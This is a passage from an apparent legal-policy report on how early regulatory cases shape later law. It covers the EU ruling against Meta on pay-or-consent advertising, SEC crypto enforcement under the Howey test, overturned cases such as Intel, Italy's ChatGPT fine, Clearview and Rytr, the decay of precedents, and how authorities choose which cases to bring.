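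The Commission gave two reasons for its decision against Meta. First, Meta had not offered users the specific choice the law required, because a paid version is not equivalent to a free one. Second, users had not consented freely, because Meta had far more power than they did, refusing had negative consequences, and there was no free alternative without personalised ads. In assessing consent, the Commission had to take account of the Board's standards. Seven years after noyb's complaint, a regulator finally fined a company for making people choose between their privacy and a free service, but under a law other than the GDPR.

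The Commission took 13 months. It could move faster than Ireland because it did not need other authorities to agree to a draft, and the Court of Justice and the Board had already done much of the legal work. Its decision is narrower than a GDPR ruling on the same question would have been, because it applies an obligation that only gatekeepers have. It does not settle, for example, whether a newspaper may ask readers to pay or accept tracking.

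The fine covered only Meta's November 2023 model. By the time of the decision, Meta had added a free option with less personalised ads. BEUC (2026), a federation of European consumer groups, criticises Meta for showing this option late in the process and describing it in unclear and slanted language. In December 2025 Meta committed to offering a clearer choice from January 2026, according to the European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025). A Commission spokesman called this a "very good step forward" but said it did not automatically close the case, according to LexisNexis. BEUC called an earlier round of Meta's changes minor and argues that the 2026 version still falls short of EU law.

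### Appeals

Meta has appealed against the Commission's decision. In a June 2026 case that did not concern the advertising choice, it persuaded the General Court that the Digital Markets Act should not cover Facebook Marketplace, its classified ads service, according to The Irish Times' *Meta scores a rare win on EU regulation* (2026).

The GDPR appeals had to wait for a February 2026 ruling that let WhatsApp challenge the European Data Protection Board directly. The case concerns a €225 million fine for poor transparency. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026) that the Board's decision affected WhatsApp directly because it left the Irish regulator no discretion. PPC Land's *Europe's top court hands data controllers new weapon against privacy watchdogs* reports that national courts must now pause any case that depends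 on the validity of a Board decision being challenged in the EU courts.

Healy and Hunt (2026) write in *Challenging European Data Protection Board decisions* that the ruling should also allow four other challenges by Meta and WhatsApp to go ahead. One contests the Board's decision on Facebook's use of the contract basis. Another concerns a €1.2 billion fine over data transfers to the US, a dispute that began with a complaint by Schrems in 2013. The General Court heard a third, against the October 2023 ban, on 5 March 2026, according to Newman (2026) in *Meta Platforms asks EU court to annul 'urgent' decision*.

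Meta argues, among other things, that the Board exceeded its powers. If the General Court agrees about the 2022 decision, the Irish fines based on it could be overturned. Meta still could not return to the contract argument, because the Court of Justice rejected it in a case that does not depend on the Board's decision.

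## An old test for a new asset: securities law and crypto

The GDPR was days old when the complaints about Google and Facebook arrived, but American securities law was 84 years old when companies began selling crypto tokens to the public in large numbers in 2017. The SEC relied on that law instead of asking Congress for a new statute. It argued that selling a token to pay for unwritten software was the same kind of transaction as selling a strip of citrus grove, the subject of the leading 1940s case on unusual investments.

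### The grove

The *Howey* test has four parts: an investment of money, in a common enterprise, with an expectation of profit, from the efforts of others. The Supreme Court originally said the profit had to come "solely" from others' efforts, but appeals courts later loosened this, so an investment can still be a security if the buyer does a little of the work. A seller must either register a security with the SEC, which involves audited accounts and detailed disclosure, or find an exemption.

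Howey's customers had little use for the land. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, 31 of 42 buyers bought less than five acres each, averaging 1.33 acres. Each acre was an unfenced row of 48 trees. The service contract usually ran for ten years with no right to cancel, and it gave Howey's sister company full possession of the land. That company pooled the fruit and paid each owner a share of the net profit. Many buyers were guests at Howey's resort hotel, where staff pointed out the groves and gave a sales talk to interested guests. The company told them profits had reached 20% in the 1943–44 season.

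The lower courts had treated the sale of land and the agreement to manage it as two ordinary transactions. The Supreme Court considered them together, which is why its ruling could apply to other kinds of assets. It defined a security by the relationship between the buyer and the promoter, so what was sold hardly mattered. Courts have since found investment contracts in sales of payphones and of chinchillas for breeding. The justices also rejected the appeals court's view that a sale cannot be an investment contract if the buyer gets something with intrinsic value. A company therefore cannot avoid the test just by showing that its token has a use.

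Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented, noting that nine of the 51 buyers had not taken the service contract and that all 51 had inspected the land before buying. He saw no sign that Congress wanted to cover "every innocent transaction" merely because a dishonest seller might use the same form. Crypto companies later made much the same complaint.

### The same test on a token sale

Suppose a start-up wants to build a network on which people rent out spare disk space. Before writing most of the software, it sells 100 million tokens at 20 cents each and announces that users will one day pay for storage with them.

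Buyers pay in dollars or in ether, a cryptocurrency with a market price, so they have invested money. The start-up puts all $20 million into development, and every token gains or loses value with the project. Appeals courts disagree about what else can make an enterprise common, but pooling like this is usually enough.

Expected profit depends more on the details. Someone who spends $10,000 receives 50,000 tokens, probably enough for far more storage than they will ever need, and the start-up has promised to get the token listed on exchanges, so that buyer is hoping to resell. If the company had instead sold small amounts to people who needed storage that week, the sale would probably not meet this part of the test. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that shares in a New York housing cooperative were not securities, because the buyers wanted somewhere to live. The token sale also meets the requirement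 that profit come from the efforts of others, because only the start-up is going to build the network.

So the first sale is an investment contract. Three years later, the network is running, thousands of unconnected people operate it, and the start-up has little left to do. If a stranger then buys identical tokens from another stranger on an exchange, the third and fourth parts of the test are open to argument. The oranges in Howey did not raise this problem, since nobody thinks a shopper who buys one is investing in the grove. But tokens go on trading, often at prices that follow the promoter's announcements, and judges have had to decide whether the original bargain carries over to these later sales.

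### A warning with no defendant

The SEC began with an easy case, an investment fund called The DAO that ran on software on the Ethereum blockchain. In 2016 The DAO sold tokens for ether then worth about $150 million. Token holders would vote on which projects to fund and share the returns. That June, an attacker exploited a flaw in the code and diverted about a third of the ether.

On 25 July 2017 the SEC published a report on the sale but brought no charges. Section 21(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets it publish the findings of an investigation in this way. The SEC (2017) cautioned sellers that whether the securities laws applied to tokens depended on the facts and the economic realities of the sale, "regardless of the terminology or technology used".

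The DAO's best argument would have been that its holders voted, so their profits came from their own efforts. The SEC answered that the fund's creators had picked the "curators" who decided which proposals reached a vote, and that thousands of scattered, pseudonymous holders could not realistically control the fund. Davis Polk told clients in *SEC Confirms Some Initial Coin Offerings Are Illegal* that The DAO's facts "easily met" the *Howey* test.

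The SEC announced its interpretation considerately, giving its reasons at length and punishing nobody for being first. But the fund was defunct, so nobody argued the other side or had an order to appeal. The SEC had also picked a fund that promised investment returns, so a company whose token gave access to a service learned much less from the report.

In December 2017, the SEC stopped Munchee, a restaurant-review app, from selling a token that diners would eventually be able to spend on meals. Munchee refunded its buyers and settled without a penalty. In June 2018, William Hinman, a senior SEC official, suggested in a speech that sales of a token could stop counting as securities sales once its network was "sufficiently decentralized", and that ether had already reached that point. He was giving his own view, which was not binding, but companies relied on it for years.

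### Telegram and Ripple

In 2018 the messaging company Telegram raised $1.7 billion by selling 175 buyers contracts for a token called the Gram, which it would deliver once its blockchain was ready. Telegram treated the contracts as securities and relied on an exemption for sales to wealthy investors. It argued that the Gram itself would not be a security, because people would be using it as a currency by the time buyers received it.

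The SEC sued in October 2019, weeks before the planned delivery of Grams, and in March 2020 Judge P. Kevin Castel in Manhattan blocked the delivery. He treated the contracts and the expected resale of Grams to the public as one scheme, much as the Supreme Court had joined the deed to the service contract. The first buyers had bought at a discount and had a strong incentive to sell quickly. Their resales would in effect have been an unregistered public offering by Telegram. Telegram gave up the project, returned $1.2 billion and paid an $18.5 million penalty.

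The SEC's case against Ripple Labs was harder, because Ripple's token, XRP, had been trading for years before the agency sued in December 2020. In July 2023 Judge Analisa Torres, in the same courthouse, split the case by type of buyer. She held that Ripple had sold investment contracts when it sold about $729 million of XRP to institutions under written contracts. Its sales of about $758 million more on exchanges did not qualify, because buyers there could not tell whether their money went to Ripple or to some other holder. Nor did the tokens Ripple gave to employees and developers, who had paid no money for them.

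Both judges accepted that a token is not a security in itself, but they disagreed about sales to people who buy it on the open market. Castel saw sales to those buyers as the last step in the promoter's plan, while Torres looked at what each group of buyers could know when it paid. A lawyer could reconcile the two rulings on their facts, since the Gram did not yet exist and XRP was an established product. Torres's ruling is much harder to reconcile with Judge Jed Rakoff's. Eighteen days after she ruled, in a case against another crypto company, Terraform Labs, he declined to follow her because *Howey* did not distinguish between buying directly and buying in a resale. All three judges sat in the same district, and none had to follow the others' rulings.

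Torres's reading oddly protects institutions with lawyers but not members of the public. It does take the words of *Howey* seriously, because a promoter has to lead the investor to expect profits, which is hard when the investor may never have heard of the promoter. Still, anyone trading on an exchange can read the same announcements as an institution, and many traders do.

Torres ordered Ripple to pay about $125 million, though the SEC had asked for nearly $2 billion. Both sides appealed, then dropped their appeals in August 2025.

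### Coinbase

The SEC's case against Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, could have settled the question. The agency sued in June 2023, claiming that at least 13 of the tokens on the site were securities and that Coinbase was therefore running an unregistered exchange. Coinbase had the money to fight, and it could point out that the SEC had reviewed a description of its business in 2021 before letting it list its own shares on the stock market.

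Judge Katherine Polk Failla let most of the SEC's case against Coinbase go ahead in March 2024, agreeing with Rakoff on resales. In January 2025, because judges disagreed about how *Howey* applies to trades on an exchange, she allowed Coinbase to take the question to the federal appeals court in New York before any trial. A new administration took office that month. On 27 February the SEC dropped the case permanently, with no payment, and said it was reforming its approach to crypto and was not judging the claims. It dropped its cases against the exchanges Kraken and Binance in the following months.

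Nearly eight years after the DAO Report, no appeals court had ruled on whether ordinary trading in tokens falls under securities law. The question affected far more money than any single token sale, but the SEC had litigated it only up to the point where a ruling would have bound other judges in the region.

### What replaced the cases

Under new leaders, the SEC set up a Crypto Task Force in January 2025 and published a general interpretation of the word "security" in March 2026 (Free Writings, *SEC Proposes New Regulation Crypto Assets*, 2026). The interpretation took effect on 23 March (SEC, 2026), and the CFTC, which had claimed authority over virtual currencies since its Coinflip order, joined it. It classifies digital commodities, digital collectibles, digital tools and stablecoins (tokens meant to hold a steady price) as "not securities" (Bloomberg Government, *SEC Clarifies Application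 of Securities Laws to Cryptoassets*, 2026). A token in one of these groups can still become subject to an investment contract under *Howey*, and the interpretation also addresses when a token stops being subject to one, according to *Crypto* (2026), a post on the securities lawyers' site TheCorporateCounsel.net.

In August 2026 the SEC proposed rules, *Regulation Crypto Assets* (2026), that would exempt two kinds of offering from registration: those of up to $5 million over four years and those of up to $75 million in any 12 months. Issuers would still have to make disclosures and would remain liable for fraud. Under a separate safe harbour, an issuer could file a form certifying that it had finished, or permanently stopped, the work it promised buyers. The investment contract would then have "ceased to exist", though the SEC could dispute the certificate, according to Fintech and Digital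 Assets' *SEC Proposes Tailored Exemptions for Cryptoasset Offerings* (2026). For the storage network in the example above, this would provide a procedure for deciding when the start-up's job is done. The rules were not in force when they were proposed, and the SEC still had to collect comments, according to Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposes “Regulation Crypto Assets”* (2026).

Congress has done less. In July 2025 it passed a law on stablecoins, and the House approved the broader CLARITY Act, which would divide oversight of crypto between the SEC and the CFTC. The CLARITY Act failed a procedural vote in the Senate on 15 September 2026, which NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) describes as a stinging defeat. The vote was 49 to 50, according to Williams (2026) in *Trump-Backed Crypto Bill Crashes Into Senate Roadblock*. In mid-November, Daodu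 (2026) was still asking in *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* whether the bill could pass before January.

*Howey* remains the law. The SEC can exempt a sale from registration, but it cannot overrule the Supreme Court's reading of the statute, and judges no longer have to defer to the agency's own interpretation. A buyer who loses money on a token can still sue its seller and ask a court to apply the four-part *Howey* test afresh.

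### The quarrel over regulation by enforcement

Critics call the SEC's earlier approach "regulation by enforcement". Its current chairman, Paul Atkins, also uses the phrase and has described the approach as forcing a "square peg in a round hole", according to Reed Smith's *SEC Proposes New Crypto Offering Framework, Marking Shift from “Regulation by Enforcement”*.

Their best argument is that companies lacked notice. A company could read *Howey*, the DAO Report and Hinman's speech carefully and still not know whether listing a given token was illegal, and three judges in the same courthouse could not agree. Yet the penalties applied to past conduct. In *Howey* itself, two lower courts had ruled that the company's sales were lawful, but the Supreme Court held that even a "bona fide mistake as to the law" was no excuse.

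Critics also say that an agency can choose weak defendants. LBRY, a small video-sharing company in New Hampshire, fought the SEC and lost in 2022. The SEC lowered the penalty it sought from $22 million to about $112,000 because LBRY could not pay more, and the company closed. The SEC then cited the ruling as precedent against larger opponents.

Another objection is that lawsuits are limited in what they can produce. *Regulation by Enforcement*, a 2024 article in the *Southern California Law Review*, describes rulemaking as a "creative act" and enforcement as a more "destructive" one. A judge can stop a token sale but can't write a disclosure form that tells buyers who controls the code or how many tokens the founders kept. The SEC's ordinary forms don't ask for that information, so issuers that wanted to register had trouble doing so in a useful way.

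Defenders of the SEC's approach argue that nobody needed notice that raising money from the public on a promise of profits was regulated, because it had been since 1933. One of them, a former SEC official, called the phrase "regulation by enforcement" "bogus". Promoters keep inventing new ways to package investments, and as Scalia noted, a rule comes too late for the first of them. Cases can also stop a sale before the money is gone. The DAO Report came 14 months after The DAO's sale closed, and by then thousands of other tokens were already on their way to market.

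*Chenery* lets agencies choose between making rules and bringing cases, but *Regulation by Enforcement* points out that courts have not said whether an agency may bring cases in order to avoid the safeguards of rulemaking. In July 2022 Coinbase formally asked the SEC for rules, and the SEC refused 17 months later. A federal appeals court held in January 2025 that the SEC had not properly explained its refusal, but it did not order the agency to write rules.

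The crypto cases support the defenders on token sales but the critics on token trading. Judges applied *Howey* with little difficulty when a company sold tokens directly to investors to fund development, as in the Telegram and LBRY cases and the institutional sales in Ripple's. Torres rejected Ripple's claim that it had lacked fair notice about those sales. Companies could not have had the same notice about trades on exchanges, because how *Howey* applied to them was unsettled. The SEC asserted its own reading through lawsuits, and brought more of them as the uncertainty grew. *Regulation by Enforcement* counts 30 crypto actions in 2021, 50% more than in 2020, and about 140 in total by mid-2023.

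The complaint about weak opponents only partly fits the SEC's crypto cases. Many early defendants were small, but the SEC also sued Telegram, Ripple, Coinbase and Binance, all of which could afford the best lawyers in the country. The complaint fits the FTC's privacy programme much better. Against strong defendants, the SEC won where its theory was sound and had trouble where it was ambitious, which is how adversarial testing should work. But the agency spoiled the test by withdrawing before the appeal.

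Both sides of the debate over timing can cite the new rules. The SEC took 19 months to get from a task force to a proposal, even though its leaders wanted one and the industry was asking for it. A rule begun in the summer of 2017 would have missed most of that boom. But the agency had from 2017 to 2025, and Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes New “Regulation Crypto Assets”* describes those years as nearly a decade of informal guidance and enforcement. A case was a reasonable first response to The DAO, but by the time Coinbase asked for rules, urgency no longer did much to explain why the SEC was still relying on enforcement.

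### Firms that followed an abandoned reading

The companies that settled earliest benefited least from the change. Paragon, which sold tokens for the cannabis industry, settled in 2018, paid $250,000 and agreed to register its tokens and offer refunds, and was bankrupt within a year. Kraken paid $30 million in February 2023 and closed its American staking service, which paid customers rewards for locking up their tokens to help run blockchains. Coinbase faced a similar claim over staking, refused to settle and paid nothing. In May 2025 SEC staff said that several common forms of staking did not involve securities.

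The two NFT sellers that the SEC pursued in 2023 are in a similar position. Both paid to settle and agreed to destroy the tokens they still held. The agency now lists digital collectibles as non-securities. That doesn't strictly make the old orders wrong, because a seller's promises can still make a collectible part of an investment contract, but an artist who read the orders and the list would draw opposite conclusions about the risk.

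A company that has lost in court may not get relief even if the agency agrees to it. In 2025 Ripple and the SEC jointly asked Torres to lift her injunction and reduce the penalty from $125 million to $50 million. She refused, ruling that the parties could not set aside a final judgment by agreement, and the full penalty stood.

The SEC generally has five years to seek a penalty, so after a new president takes office in January 2029, it could still seek one for a token sale made in late 2026. The Securities Act protects people who act in good faith on an SEC rule, even if the agency later repeals it or a court strikes it down. It is less certain that this protection covers the March 2026 interpretation, and it does not cover an official's speech or a company's inferences from someone else's settlement. Issuers therefore have a practical reason to want the August proposal finalized, whatever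 they think of its terms.

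## Early cases that did not last

People still remember the SEC's abandoned crypto cases because the agency dropped them recently. Lawyers soon forget most enforcement actions that come to nothing, but they still teach and cite cases like *Grundig* and GeoCities because the rules that grew out of them remain in use. This creates survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a group by the members that lasted. Famous first cases show that an early decision can fix the meaning of a rule for decades, but not that this happens often.

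Suppose regulators bring 100 first cases and ten produce a lasting norm. A historian who traces today's norms back to their first cases will find only those ten, so first cases will seem always to produce lasting norms. Finding the real rate would require listing first cases as they open and following every one, including those that close quietly. The nearest available figures, Heim's on closed investigations and Schrepel's on overturned decisions, cover EU competition cases in general.

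The best-known failures are a biased sample too, because they involve famous companies or new technology. They are more useful for understanding why early decisions fail than for estimating how many do.

### Intel's rebates

In 2004 the European Commission began investigating the chipmaker Intel after complaints from its smaller rival AMD, according to LexBlog. The Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion in May 2009. Intel had given rebates to Dell, Hewlett-Packard (HP), NEC and Lenovo for buying most of their chips from it, according to Reuters' *Europe's top court rules for Intel to end long-running antitrust case* (2024). It had also paid HP, Acer and Lenovo to delay, cancel or restrict particular computers with AMD chips, payments the Commission called "naked" restrictions.

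The Commission had a strong precedent for its case against Intel's rebates. Since a 1979 ruling against the drugmaker Hoffmann-La Roche, EU law had presumed that a dominant firm abuses its position if it rewards customers for buying only from it. The Commission also calculated whether the rebates could have shut out a competitor as efficient as Intel, although it thought the law did not require this.

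As a simplified example, suppose a computer maker needs 1,000 chips and has to buy 700 of them from the dominant firm because its own customers insist on that brand. The list price is €100, with 10% off everything if the maker buys all 1,000 there, for a total of €90,000. If it buys 300 chips from a rival instead, it loses the discount and pays €70,000 for the other 700, so the rival has to charge less than about €67 a chip. If a chip costs €60 to make, an equally efficient rival can still compete. But if the maker could switch only 200 chips, the rival would have to charge less than €50 and would lose money on each one. The result depends on an estimate of how many chips the maker could have switched, which both sides can dispute for years.

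The General Court upheld the whole decision in 2014 without relying on the calculation. In 2017 the Court of Justice sent the case back, because a company that offers evidence that its rebates could not shut out competitors is entitled to have that evidence examined. The General Court then found that the Commission had not proved its case on the rebates. In 2022 it annulled the entire fine because it could not tell how much was for the naked restrictions, according to Noerr's *No clarity on exclusivity rebates*.

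The Commission lost its final appeal in October 2024. The General Court did not have to look for other reasoning that might have saved the decision, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Court of Justice upholds the annulment by the General Court* (2024). The FTC had lost its order in *Sperry & Hutchinson* for a similar reason. Steptoe's *Our take on Intel's billion dollar fine overturned* describes the outcome as ending the legal presumption that these rebates were harmful.

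The Court of Justice weakened that presumption after 38 years, and eight years after the Commission's decision against Intel. In the meantime, dominant firms in other industries had good reason to avoid such rebates, although it is hard to know how many gave them up. Intel fits poorly with the theory of path dependence, because judges had repeatedly confirmed the old rule and lawyers had based their advice on it. The courts still weakened the rule once they wanted evidence of effects, much as the US Supreme Court abandoned its ban on territorial restrictions in *Sylvania*.

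The finding against the naked restrictions survived. Paying a customer to hold back a rival's product is openly anticompetitive, so nobody needed to estimate how many chips the customer could have switched. The Commission issued a new decision on the restrictions in September 2023, with a fine of €376 million. In December 2025 the General Court upheld the decision but cut the fine to €237 million, partly because the restrictions affected relatively few computers, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Microprocessors market* (2025).

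### Italy's fine for ChatGPT

In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened a case on its own initiative after press reports of a bug in ChatGPT, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). Within days it temporarily banned OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, from using the personal data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban in April on condition that OpenAI made changes. OpenAI agreed to make its privacy policy more visible and to give people in the EU a form to opt out of having their data used in training, according to the IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*.

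The penalty took much longer. In a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced in December, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. Among other things, it found that OpenAI had not shown that it had identified a legal basis for training its models before it started. Every company that trains models on Europeans' personal data must also identify a legal basis first.

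On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision without ruling on the question, because it held that the Garante had been the wrong authority to decide. When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, OpenAI had no establishment in the EU, so any national authority could act. But on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had brought formal charges, the Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's new Irish company as its European base. The Irish regulator thus became the lead authority under the one-stop shop.

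The Garante sent Ireland the violations it considered ongoing and kept the ones it considered complete. The judge rejected this division. She relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, under which a pending case moves to the new lead authority unless a final decision already exists. She also objected that the Garante's approach would make a court analyse the violations before it could tell which authority had the power to rule on them.

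The French fine against Google survived a similar move because Google gave its Irish company responsibility for European data the day after CNIL fined it. OpenAI's Irish company, by contrast, won recognition more than eight months before the Italian fine. The court did not need to decide OpenAI's nine other objections, so it neither confirmed nor refuted the Garante's view of training data.

A court suspended the fine in March 2025, less than five months after the Garante imposed it, in return for a guarantee of the full amount. The Garante later removed the decision from its website, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). By then OpenAI had long since made the changes it promised in 2023 in response to the emergency ban, which the court did not review. The judge noted that the GDPR still lets national authorities take provisional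 measures in urgent cases, so other regulators can probably still impose similar emergency bans.

### Clearview in the British tribunals

The American company Clearview AI collects photographs of faces from the public internet and converts them into measurements that software can compare. Police and security agencies pay to search its database of tens of billions of images. In May 2022 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined the company £7,552,800, according to Clifford Chance's *The reach of GDPR and the breadth of behavioural monitoring* (2025), and issued an enforcement notice.

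Clearview argued that British and EU data protection law did not cover it, and the tribunals took up that issue before considering whether it had broken the law. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO, agreed with Clearview. It held that the company's work was within the law's geographic reach but outside its subject matter, according to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*. Clearview served foreign governments, and the GDPR does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law.

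The Upper Tribunal, the next court up, reversed this in October 2025. According to the official summary of *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), the exclusion covers only activities over which EU member states have kept control. The judges also read the GDPR's geographic reach broadly. It applies to a foreign company whose data use is "related to" monitoring people's behaviour. The judges held that software can monitor people by collecting and sorting data for possible later use, with no human watching, and that a company can be covered because of the monitoring its clients do.

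Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case over three days in October 2026. Privacy International, a charity that supports the regulator, argues that only states can claim state immunity, and that Clearview must lose if the court finds that the company itself monitors behaviour (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

The ICO's view of its own powers therefore stood for 17 months, was rejected for two years, and has been upheld since October 2025, subject to the appeal. Four and a half years after the fine, no tribunal has decided whether Clearview broke the law by collecting the photographs. The company was still arguing in October that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*), which suggests it has not deleted the data. Other companies that scrape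 faces have had no settled ruling to rely on.

The identity of Clearview's customers caused much of the delay. If Clearview had sold searches to shops, the First-tier Tribunal would have had no reason to consider the activities of foreign governments. Slaughter and May's *London calling* suggests that the ICO has since preferred settlements to avoid such expensive appeals. But the ICO can win them. *TikTok loses court battle over £12.7m child privacy fine* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that in August 2026 TikTok lost its challenge to a £12.7 million fine over children's data.

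### Rytr and the new majority

Rytr sold an AI writing service that included a tool for drafting customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that some subscribers had used the tool to produce thousands of reviews. It claimed that Rytr had given others the means to deceive consumers, and that it was unfair to offer a tool that could generate reviews in bulk without regard for accuracy. Rytr settled, and on 16 December 2024 the FTC approved an order that banned it from offering any service for generating reviews or testimonials.

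Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented from the Rytr order. Ferguson argued that the FTC's theory would equally condemn anyone who makes "pencils, paper, printers, computers". He became chairman the next month. In July 2025 the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review its past orders for undue burdens on AI. The FTC set aside the Rytr order on 22 December, after the ban had lasted one year and six days. This was its first such step under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC sets aside Rytr final order*.

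The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* explains that a company can be liable for supplying the means of deception in at least three situations: when it wrote the deceptive material, sold a product that is deceptive by nature, or had reason to know that its customer would deceive people. A serious weakness of the 2024 complaint is that it did not allege that any fake review had been published, let alone that Rytr knew of one. Still, a judge might have inferred knowledge from a single user generating thousands of reviews. Because Rytr had settled, no judge considered either view.

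The statute and the alleged facts were the same in both years, but the FTC's majority had changed, as the SEC's had when it dropped its crypto cases. Rytr only had to agree when the FTC offered to cancel its order, whereas LabMD had to fight the agency in court for years to escape one. Rytr's order had also required it to keep records and report to the FTC, according to Parker Poe's *FTC reopens and vacates prior order against AI* (2025). It is unclear how many other companies withdrew similar tools.

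The new majority kept the older, simpler theory, saying it would still act against companies that deceive people about what their AI can do. It cited its January 2025 order against DoNotPay as an example.

### How fast rulings lose force

Most rulings that lose influence are never overturned; judges instead cite them less and less. Black and Spriggs (2013), in *The Citation and Depreciation of U.S. Supreme Court Precedent*, measured this decline for all 6,299 decisions the Supreme Court issued between its 1946 and 2004 terms. Between a decision's first and twentieth years, citations fell by about 81% in the Supreme Court and 85% in the courts of appeals. Much of the decline came in the first few years, according to a review on Jotwell.

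State courts show a similar pattern. Chang and Miller (2024), in *Decay of Precedents in State Supreme Courts*, used three databases of more than 100,000 citations each and found that citations drop by a roughly constant proportion each year. This steady rate suggests that the decline does not depend on the events of any particular period.

Black and Spriggs also tested why some rulings fade more slowly. Political distance between the justices who made a decision and the current justices made almost no difference. Rulings that the Court had interpreted often, or that were central to its network of citations, faded more slowly, but most of that advantage was gone after about a decade. This fits the idea that early attention helps a ruling last, but suggests the help is temporary.

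Citations are an imperfect measure of a ruling's force. A ruling may be so clear that nobody litigates the point any more, so it governs everyone's conduct without being cited. Courts may also keep citing a ruling that no longer holds. *After the Override* (Broughman and Widiss, 2017) found that courts went on citing some Supreme Court decisions that Congress had replaced with new legislation, probably because lawyers and judges had missed the change or found it ambiguous. Citations fell much further when the Supreme Court itself had overruled a decision, according to *How Courts Do and Don't Respond to Statutory Overrides*. An outdated enforcement decision could remain in compliance manuals in the same way. But these studies cover only court rulings, and regulators' decisions may lose influence at a different speed.

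### What may separate lasting cases from failed ones

A few cases with known outcomes can only suggest hypotheses. A fair test would apply those hypotheses to new cases before their outcomes are known.

A decision may be more likely to last if the authority can prove the violation from a contract, a screen or a broken promise, without an economic model. The findings on naked restrictions lasted longer than those on rebates, and the Grundig contract and Google's pre-ticked box were similarly direct evidence. In the Android case, the General Court struck out the findings on certain revenue-sharing payments, partly because of errors in the Commission's as-efficient-competitor test. The Court of Justice upheld the remaining €4.1 billion fine in July 2026 (*Diritto e nuove tecnologie*, 2026). The main counterexample is *Microsoft*, whose test has lasted 25 years even though it requires courts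 to weigh effects. However, that test is a method for judging practices, which is easier to keep than a verdict on a particular practice.

Doubts about an authority's power over the defendant may also be especially dangerous, because they can undo a decision whatever its merits. Such doubts undid a decision in Italy and have held up the Clearview case since 2022. CNIL's fine against Google faced the same objection, but the facts about Google's Irish office supported the regulator's position.

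Support across political lines probably helps a precedent last. Benjamin and Desmarais found that later courts were more likely to overrule, criticise or question Supreme Court opinions whose majorities were ideologically narrow, after controlling for the number of justices who joined. If the same is true of agencies, the FTC would be more likely to set aside orders that split its commissioners along party lines, as the Rytr order did, than unanimous ones.

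Finally, to last, a decision may need a top court or a legislature to adopt its interpretation before the agency's leadership changes. Both adopted the interpretation in the Google Shopping decision, but neither adopted the SEC's theory about token exchanges. A court can settle the law even when the authority loses, as happened in the Australian financial regulator's lending case against the bank Westpac.

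## How first cases get picked, and what chance distorts

Case selection is the choice of which possible violations become cases. Authorities make some of these choices deliberately, but complainants, journalists and the companies themselves make many others, usually without considering how the case will affect anyone else.

### Routes into an investigation

Complaints are the most visible way that first cases get picked. Data protection authorities have to deal with the complaints they receive, so two campaign groups were able to put personalised advertising before them in the GDPR's first week. Complainants have their own reasons. UNEF went to the Commission about Grundig while Consten was suing UNEF, and the FTC got its evidence against LabMD from a security company whose services LabMD had turned down. A complaint can be right despite such motives, and complainants often know things that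 officials don't. But regulators may overlook a firm for years if no competitor has a grievance against it.

Incidents usually reach authorities through the press. Italy's ChatGPT case began with news reports of a bug, and the EU's AI Office has also sent requests for information after incidents. Some companies report themselves. A cartel member that confesses in return for leniency chooses when to do so, probably when it fears that another member is about to confess.

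Politicians have some influence too. Under a 2019 EU directive, governments may not instruct a competition authority about a particular case, but they may set general priorities. In the US, the White House told the FTC to review its past AI orders, and the FTC then cancelled its order against Rytr.

An authority's internal procedures affect which cases it picks, in ways that outsiders rarely see. *Priority Setting as the Blind Spot of Administrative Law Enforcement* (Brook and Cseres, 2024) gives an example from the European Commission. Until at least the 1970s, 20 or more officials reviewed a decision to open an investigation, but a single staff member could let a matter drop and very few colleagues would know. Staff skills also matter, and Hungary's competition authority considers whether it has the expertise to pursue a case quickly.

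Authorities also prefer cases they expect to win. The FTC's privacy staff avoided close ones. Deadlines may also discourage authorities from taking on complex investigations. About a third of the competition authorities that Brook and Cseres studied work under time limits, and in Italy a court may annul the whole decision if the authority misses its deadline.

### The blind spot

Brook and Cseres, competition law scholars, studied the rules that govern these choices at the European Commission and the national authorities of the 27 EU countries and the UK. For each authority, they collected the legislation, court rulings and policy papers in force up to December 2020, sent a written questionnaire and interviewed officials. They then compared the authorities on seven points, including whether the law lets them ignore a possible violation, whether they have the staff and money to choose freely,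 and whether they check afterwards how well they chose.

Of the authorities studied, 48% had an agenda naming the industries or practices they would focus on. Greece's authority had one but kept it private. Publishing an agenda makes an authority more accountable, but it may also prompt firms to hide evidence. 24% of the authorities had no criteria for judging individual cases, whether set by the legislature or by themselves. Only 21% had assessed the effects of their priorities, and most of those had done so informally or in a short passage of an annual report.

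The authorities also differed in how freely they could decline cases. Some could ignore a violation much as an American prosecutor can. Others, including those in France and Spain before the 2019 directive, had to investigate every possible violation they learned of. Many in central and eastern Europe could decline a case only if doing so served the public interest. Brook and Cseres do not call any of these systems the best. An authority that must justify every refusal is easier to hold to account but may spend its time on trivial matters, while one that never has to explain itself can plan strategically but can also play favourites unnoticed.

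Case selection has been called a blind spot because courts and scholars look at the cases that authorities bring and seldom at how they chose them. If an authority never opens a case, there may be no decision for anyone to appeal. Courts mostly check that the authority stayed within its legal powers. Even the authorities' own officials lacked a shared vocabulary for case selection, and many did not distinguish an agenda from the criteria for choosing a particular case.

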